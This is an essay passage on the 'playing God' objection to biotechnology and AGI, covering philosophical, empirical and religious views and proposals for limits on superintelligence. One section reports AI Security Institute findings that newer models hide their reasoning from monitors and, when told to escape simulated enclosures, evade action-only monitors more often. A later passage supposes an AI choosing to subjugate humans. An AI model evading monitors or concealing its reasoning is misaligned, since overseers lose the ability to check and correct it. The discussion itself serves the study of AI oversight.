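The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, in *How to Play the “Playing God” Card* (2020), tries to give the phrase a use that doesn't depend on religion or on leaving nature alone. His argument has two premises: we should not play God, and using a certain technology amounts to playing God. It follows that we should not use the technology. To play God, in his sense, is to pretend to be all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. He proposes three questions to establish whether someone is doing so:

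1. Could the technology get out of human control?
2. Could it have consequences that nobody foresees?
3. Could people misuse it?

The more often the answer is yes, the stronger the argument. The answers also indicate what to do next, whether that is passing laws against misuse or improving the engineering to prevent loss of control. Mizrahi applies the questions to autonomous weapons as well as genetic engineering.

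For mirror bacteria, the answer to all three questions is clearly yes. Scientists could make them depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but evolution or human error could defeat that safeguard, and a malicious engineer could remove it. However, the answers are also yes for almost everything else. Cars, for example, get out of control, had consequences that nobody foresaw, and are used in crimes. The questions cover only what could happen, but we need to know how likely it is and how bad it would be. A yes also does not show that anyone is pretending to be all-powerful, since a laboratory that plans for accidents has admitted that it is not.

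Mizrahi denies that he has merely renamed the argument from bad consequences. He says his argument rests on the contrast between humans and the concept of God, and that it concerns what is morally right, whereas the standard argument concerns what serves a person's goals. But people can worry about consequences for moral reasons, and all three of his questions are about what might go wrong. His version lets atheists make the objection, including about machines, but he gives up the idea that a completely safe technology could still be wrong.

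Massimiliano Simons, in *Playing God* (2022), wants to keep that idea. He points out that Mizrahi's account would let people use any technology once they were capable enough, and that Mizrahi does not say how capable they must be. Simons thinks the objection concerns questions that no amount of knowledge would settle. For example, biologists find no sharp line between life and death, but a society needs one to decide when to hold a funeral. It also has to decide who counts as a person. Simons calls these lines symbolic distinctions. They are conventions, but religions have traditionally presented them as given from outside society, which kept people from arguing about them endlessly.

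On this account, scientists play God when they cross or erase such a line, because they seem to claim an authority to redraw it that science does not have. Simons cites the ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies and said in 2007 that Venter and his colleagues had "breached a societal boundary". Telling such critics that nature contains no sharp boundary does not answer them, because their objection does not depend on one. Simons thinks people change their symbolic distinctions much as they convert to a religion, through stories and experiences more than through arguments. He therefore advises synthetic biologists to stop describing their work as a second creation and to present it as a continuation of very old practices.

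Simons explains why the objection persists after philosophers have refuted it, and why people without religion make it. His version might pass the comparison test, because the chemist with the first dish crosses the line between non-living and living matter and the geneticist does not. But that line matters little for bacteria, since nobody gives them rights, and it matters far less than the line between persons and things.

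Simons's argument could also be used to defend harmful distinctions, such as those of caste and race. Societies have organized themselves around both, and the people who defended those distinctions also felt that their moral world was in danger. Simons allows that we can criticize one distinction by relying on others, and he does not claim that playing God arguments are decisive. So if a technology threatens a distinction, we have a reason to ask what the distinction does for us, but we may find that we are better off without it.

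### What people mean by the phrase

Mizrahi recommended a way to use the phrase but left open how people actually use it. The psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young examined this in a series of online studies of Americans, reported in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science* (2019). They first asked 82 people how far each of 19 scientific procedures, such as human cloning, involved playing God. Another 82 people rated how morally acceptable the procedures were. The second group tended to rate a procedure as less acceptable the more the first group saw it as playing God, with a correlation of −0.50.

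In the next study, 365 people gave both ratings for four practices. The correlations were −0.45 for genetically modified food, −0.43 for childhood vaccines, −0.25 for drones that fire missiles autonomously and −0.17 for technologies that contribute to climate change. The drones are the closest these studies come to AI. This study is weaker evidence than the first, because the definition participants read included interfering in matters beyond the "(appropriate)" sphere of human influence. So agreeing that a practice fitted the definition already implied some disapproval of it.

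Waytz and Young also built a scale from seven statements, such as "playing God is morally wrong". Among 304 people, those who scored high wanted to give less money to the National Science Foundation (a standardized effect of −0.30), and religious belief and politics did not explain the result. Another 306 people divided 30 cents between two charities that fight vitamin A deficiency. High scorers gave slightly less to the one that uses genetically modified rice, although they had read that the rice was the better solution. That effect was −0.13, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for politics and religion.

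One experiment addresses whether the phrase is just a warning about risk. Participants read about an established medical procedure with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. On a seven-point scale, they thought the new procedure involved slightly more playing God (3.36 against 3.09) and was slightly less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26). Waytz and Young conclude that aversion to playing God is more than aversion to risk. But a cautious person might doubt that a new procedure is as safe as claimed. The researchers found no such difference in playing God ratings between old and new ways of sentencing drug offenders, so novelty alone does not explain the result. However, people may expect less unexpected harm from a new way of sentencing than from a new treatment.

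The religious meaning has not disappeared. Dragojlovic and Einsiedel's *Playing God or just unnatural?* (2013) analyzed a 2010 survey of 32 European publics. According to Eurobarometer's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, the survey sampled 30,800 people in February, three months before Venter's announcement. Belief in God made people more likely to disapprove of synthetic biology. Among weak believers, it seemed to do so by bringing to mind interference with nature. Strong believers also thought that making new kinds of organisms encroached on something that belongs to God. A good many churchgoers evidently understand the objection this way, though philosophers tend to pass over this reading and theologians such as Dabrock reject it.

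Others have risks in mind. Carter, Mankad and colleagues (2021), in *Playing God and tampering with nature*, studied written answers in a survey of 4,593 Australians and found that people who objected to playing God sometimes gave meaningful information about the risks they saw. *Navigating the 'moral hazard' argument in synthetic biology's application* (2024) points out that it is unclear whether such people object because of the risks or think of the risks after they have objected. Mizrahi's three questions would suit people who object because of the risks well, but those who think of the risks afterwards would probably go on objecting even if someone answered all three.

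In their last experiment, Waytz and Young asked people to write about a time when they had played God, when someone they knew had done so, or when they had made a meal. One participant recalled catching bugs in the garden as a child and deciding which of them to kill. The participants then rated the 19 procedures from the first study. Those who had written about playing God found the procedures a little more acceptable, averaging 4.06 and 4.04 on the seven-point scale, compared with 3.82 for the meal group. The analysis covered 743 people and excluded those who could not think of an example. More people were excluded from the playing God groups, but the researchers report that this does not explain the difference. Simons would expect this result, since nobody had given the participants an argument or a new fact about cloning. For the same reason, the change in their ratings is not evidence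 that cloning is more acceptable than they had thought.

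## Building artificial minds and AGI, 2015 to 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches or exceeds humans across the whole range of mental work. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people could eventually see it as the start of AGI. AI developers had faced the charge of playing God well before then. After ChatGPT appeared, the Wall Street Journal columnist Peggy Noonan wrote that the people creating and funding AI want, "possibly unconsciously, to be God".

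The complaint that engineers play God by making a mind is often confused with the complaint that people make a god of a machine by worshipping it. Either can happen without the other. An engineer might build a conscious machine and think of it as a colleague, while a lonely user might pray to a chatbot that has no mind.

### Whether making a mind usurps God's role

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to artificial intelligence. He writes that the choice about technology is not a simple yes or no, and that innovation can be a way of sharing in divine creation. The co-creator idea appears again here, now in a pope's formal teaching. Leo also says that humanity must not be replaced or surpassed, but this limit protects human beings rather than reserving a power for God.

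Leo's limit makes more sense as a rule against treating human beings as obsolete. If "surpassed" meant outperformed at a task, engineers would have broken the rule long ago. *Antiqua et Nova*, which two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, accepts that AI can already outdo people in specialized work such as data analysis and medical diagnosis.

*Antiqua et Nova* also gives a reason why engineers could not usurp God's role even if they tried. It holds that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, body and soul, whereas a machine's "intelligence" is only its ability to produce suitable responses. A note adds that this would be true even of an AGI that appeared truly intelligent. Southern Baptist and other evangelical leaders had taken a similar position in *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* (2019). They expected AI to far surpass many human abilities,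 but wrote that God alone can create life and that no advance in AI will usurp him as the creator of life.

A believer who is sure that only God can create a soul cannot accuse anyone of stealing that power, but he can still accuse engineers of trying to. Most of them, however, are trying to build a machine that does mental work, and few claim to be making a soul. A believer who thinks that machines might one day have souls can adopt Turing's reply that God would supply the soul, as he does for children. To derive a prohibition from the divine-prerogative reading, someone would have to believe both that humans can make a mind without God's help and that God has forbidden it. Neither the Vatican nor the evangelical leaders believe that humans can do this without God's help.

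The attitude reading has more support among Catholic theologians, though they direct it at transhumanism, the movement to overcome aging and even death through technology. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), by the International Theological Commission, the Vatican's advisory body of theologians, criticizes transhumanism for "a presumption that is both naive and arrogant" and describes a dream in which people "create" themselves beyond the limits of human nature. This is close to Sandel's worry about the drive to mastery. The criticism applies to people who want to redesign themselves, including some AI developers, but it doesn't obviously apply to someone who builds a machine to look for new antibiotics.

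Ben Bayer, a philosopher at the Ayn Rand Institute, accepts the charge of playing God and tells developers to be proud of it. In *If Creating AI Is 'Playing God,' Make the Most of It*, published in New Ideal, he answers Noonan with a history much like Haldane's. Nineteenth-century critics opposed anesthesia in childbirth because they thought God had ordained that women should suffer, and people later said IVF and genetic engineering were playing God too. Bayer argues that in each case scientists used knowledge to control nature and improve human life, so people should play God more often. He also points out that in Noonan's retelling of Eden, Eve wants to know everything, whereas in Genesis the serpent promises knowledge of good and evil, which Bayer thinks any conscientious person should want.

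Bayer admits that people can do terrible harm with forces they do not understand. His example is Walter Freeman, who promoted lobotomies in the United States despite poor results and criticism from more experienced colleagues. Hundreds of patients died unnecessarily. Bayer says Freeman's fault was "criminally foolhardy ignorance" and had nothing to do with playing God. But the President's Commission had called the fear of such ignorance the rational kernel of the objection, so Bayer rejects the phrase but keeps much of what sensible people have meant by it. He also needs to show that AI developers are unlike Freeman, but he offers little evidence beyond the technology's value so far and others' work on defenses against its abuse.

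### The dispute over Babel

Ayn Rand, whom Bayer quotes, counted the Tower of Babel among the stories that condemn pride in one's own reason. Leo bases his encyclical on the same story. In Genesis, people who share one language start a tower that will reach the heavens, and God confuses their speech and scatters them. Leo contrasts the tower's builders with Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family a section to repair, and says humanity must choose between the two projects.

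Cathleen Chopra-McGowan, who teaches the Hebrew Bible at Santa Clara University, thinks Leo has misread both stories. *What 'Magnifica Humanitas' misunderstood about The Tower of Babel, Nehemiah and A.I.* (Chopra-McGowan, 2026) argues that Babel's builders were not deluded about their power. God says that nothing they propose will now be impossible for them, and scatters them to stop them from gathering too much power. Genesis treats a unified language much as it treats immortality, as something God does not want humans to have.

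Chopra-McGowan draws a political lesson from this, though taken alone it would be good evidence for the divine-prerogative reading. She argues that when all information passes through one system, whoever runs it can monitor and manipulate everyone else. She credits Leo with seeing part of this, because he rejects the idea that a single digital language could translate a person into data. But she doubts that Nehemiah is the right remedy. In the Bible he boasts of beating men and pulling out their hair because they had married foreign women, and the walls he built also kept people out. *Babel Without Jerusalem* (2026), an essay in the Spanish outlet The Objective, criticizes Leo for warning at length about Babel but barely explaining how anyone would rebuild Jerusalem.

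Jewish commentators have found several other faults in the builders of Babel. *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw* (Polonetsky and Tene, 2026), by two specialists in privacy law, collects some of these readings and applies them to AGI. In one rabbinic tale, the tower is so tall that carrying a brick to the top takes a year. The builders weep when a brick falls but keep working when a man falls. The medieval commentator Nachmanides thought the builders were resisting God's blessing to spread out and fill the earth, and the British rabbi Jonathan Sacks saw the story as the Bible's first criticism of empire. In another tale, set after God has confused the builders' languages, a builder asks for an axe, is handed a shovel, and attacks his partner in a rage.

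Polonetsky and Tene take this last scene as a warning about machines more capable than people. Even if such machines pursued the goals we gave them, they might design markets and institutions that nobody could understand. Polonetsky and Tene compare people in that position to ants, writing that "you cannot explain the bond market to an ant."

None of these faults lies in making a mind. A railroad company could also value its bricks above its workers, and an empire could impose one language without computers. The fear that people will live inside systems they cannot understand is more specific to AGI, but it belongs to the limits-of-knowledge reading because it concerns what humans can know and control. The Babel story gives believers good reasons to watch how companies build AGI and who will own it, but no clear reason to think that building it is forbidden.

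### Treating the machine as a god

*Antiqua et Nova* brings the charge of idolatry in a short passage near the end. It says that as society loses touch with God, some people turn to AI for meaning. Putting a human artifact in God's place is idolatry, which scripture forbids, and the document warns that AI may be more seductive than the old idols. They had mouths but could not speak, while AI at least gives the illusion of speaking. Yet people made AI, trained it on human writing, and keep it running with their labor. The document therefore concludes that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, and become enslaved to their own work.

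Some people talk about AI in religious terms. In The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, the bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick discusses a founder of AGI House, a group home for developers who look forward to AGI. The founder told The New York Times that Pope Leo's encyclical showed no understanding of the technology. He said that AI will achieve what many religions claim their deities could, and that if it is not literally God, it is "something analogous to the Second Coming."

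Kaebnick asks whether anyone could regulate AI if this were true, and answers with a puzzle from Plato's *Euthyphro* about whether things are good because God chooses them or God chooses them because they are good. Many believers reject the question because they think God and goodness are inseparable. Kaebnick points out that nobody can say the same of AI. An AI's choice would not make a thing good, and we can easily imagine an AI choosing something terrible, including the subjugation of humans. We would therefore have to judge its choices by our own standards, even if it had the power of a god.

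Kaebnick expects the founder to reply that AI is coming anyway. He says that if nobody can stop it, that is no reason to celebrate, and the best response might be to run for the hills. His argument is convincing because the founder described only what AI would be able to do. A machine that could cure every disease could also withhold the cures, so we can't judge from its power whether to trust it.

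The charge of idolatry is a good one against the founder, but it does not apply to most people who build AI. A practicing Christian can design an AGI and sell it as a tool without worshipping it. People without a religion can still accept Kaebnick's version of the charge, in which the fault is blind acceptance. Wiener had criticized people who hand decisions to a machine to escape responsibility, which they can do without thinking the machine is divine.

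### What makers would owe a created mind

If a machine could have experiences, its makers might wrong the machine itself. Latour had faulted Victor Frankenstein for wronging his creature by deserting it. In "A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences" (2015), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza start from the principle that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. They argue that there could be AIs that do not differ from humans in any relevant way, and that such AIs would deserve the same consideration as humans.

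One objection is that an AI would owe its existence to us, so we could treat it as we liked, provided its life was worth having. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that we would not accept this from parents. A couple may not kill their son after a few happy years, even if they would have had him only on those terms. Schwitzgebel and Garza think makers would owe their AIs more than they owe human strangers, because makers are responsible for their AIs' existence and for much of what they are like. They compare these duties to those of a parent to a child, or a god to its creatures. They also recommend that designers avoid making systems whose moral status is unclear, since people would risk either abusing a person or making sacrifices for an object.

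*Antiqua et Nova* implies that no machine could be like humans in the relevant ways, because it holds that an interior life belongs to human beings and not to their artifacts. Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument requires only that such a machine be possible, and someone who rejects that possibility has no reason to worry about duties to it.

In *Creatures and creators*, Brecka (2025), a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues that the comparison with God can work in both directions. If an AGI would not owe us worship for making it, that is some evidence that humans do not owe God worship merely for making them. If makers must promote the well-being of what they make, it is harder to explain why God allows so much suffering. And if God has no such duty to us, perhaps we would have none to an AGI. Brecka does not choose between these conclusions, but he notes that humans, unlike God,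 are not perfectly good. This difference matters because a believer may trust that a perfect God has reasons for permitting pain, but nobody should trust a software company in the same way.

In "Artificial Suffering" (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He fears that developers could create conscious systems that suffer, and then copy them in enormous numbers before anyone noticed. He wants researchers to use the time to work out which kinds of conscious experience, if any, people should create, and he accepts that their findings might shorten or extend the ban.

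Of the secular proposals, Metzinger's ban comes closest to what people who object to playing God have wanted, because it forbids making minds. But his reason is the suffering of the creature, and he would drop the ban if that danger went away. His reason also does fairly well on the comparison test. Parents have children knowing that they will suffer, but they know roughly what a human life is like, and they cannot make a million copies of a child overnight. The ban's weak point is the phrase "knowingly risks", because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, so it might cover most advanced AI research or almost none of it.

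In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues from evolution for a duty of caution. He suggests that general intelligence may be a poor survival strategy, because it may be the only one that leads a species to endanger itself. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. He concludes that if even a well-aligned AGI would inherit this liability, its makers must ensure that it can flourish before they create it. However, the comparison is lopsided because it sets a whole group of related species against a single young one. Klotz also has only one generally intelligent species to judge by, and it isn't extinct. His conclusion about responsibility is easier to accept than his argument for it, since Schwitzgebel and Garza reach a similar conclusion without the evolutionary comparison.

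### Whether people can judge the risk case by case

The President's Commission in 1982 and Mizrahi in 2020 both turned the objection into questions about what a particular technology might do. This assumes that experts can find out by examining the technology. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes three stages at which they do this with AI: they test a model for worrying tendencies before release, monitor it while people use it, and investigate when something goes wrong.

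Researchers at AISI report that AI systems are getting harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that allow monitors to catch a model doing something undesirable, and found that many are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Monitors often read the text in which a model reasons through a task, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down. These models have also become better at controlling what the text reveals when asked to. In one set of tests, researchers told models to break out of weak simulated enclosures, and recent models got past a monitor that had access only to their actions more often than earlier ones did.

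This makes the limits-of-knowledge reading stronger for AI than it was for bacteria, which may surprise biologists but can't change what a microscope shows. However, the researchers had told the models to escape, and a model that is hard to monitor need not be dangerous. Axios reported in September that models might be getting safer even as they became harder to monitor, but weaker monitoring leaves people with less evidence about whether that is true.

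People need not judge all AI together. Meteorologists can check a hurricane-forecasting program against the storms that arrive, without reading its reasoning. But if an agent works for days on tasks its owners cannot easily check, perhaps nobody can answer Mizrahi's questions about it yet. That is a good reason to wait for better methods before giving the agent more power. The danger comes from what the agent can do unobserved, and it would be just as great if the agent had no mind.

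*Antiqua et Nova* says that AI's possible threat to humanity's survival "demands serious attention", but it treats the misuse of AI by malicious people as more pressing. Better monitoring of AI systems would only partly help with such misuse.

### Proposals for limits

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable.

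Someone who thought that making such a mind was an offense against God could sign, but would have no reason to accept the conditions, because a vote cannot release people from a duty to God. For everyone else, the condition about public support addresses a problem that safety tests don't cover. A company might build a perfectly safe superintelligence and change everyone's life without asking them. Many people would resent that, and some would probably say that the company was playing God. They would mean that a few people had decided for everyone else, and public consent would answer that complaint.

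The companies themselves have since moved toward limits. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wants AI research to advance in a way that "leaves the future in humanity's hands." The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI also suggested an international body that could slow AI development, a few days after Anthropic called for the option of a pause.

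On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they would require safeguards before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Their reason was that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

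Leo, who wants humanity not to be surpassed, might welcome that sentence, but Altman and Brockman are defending people's freedom to run their own affairs. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The signatories of the 2025 statement wanted developers of superintelligence to stop until scientists and the public were satisfied, but Altman and Brockman want to continue under limits that the companies agree on. OpenAI also profits from the systems it proposes to limit, which is a reason for someone else to decide when to loosen the limits.

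Choosing who should set limits on AI is difficult. The limits need to be nearly universal, because they will not work if one company or country ignores them. Polonetsky and Tene want law and democratic institutions to have the final say over AI, but they distrust a single global framework because they expect it would impose largely Western values on everyone else. They would prefer many different laws, since they read Babel as a warning against putting the whole world under one order. But a superintelligence that a company built under the most permissive of those laws would also affect people in all the other countries.
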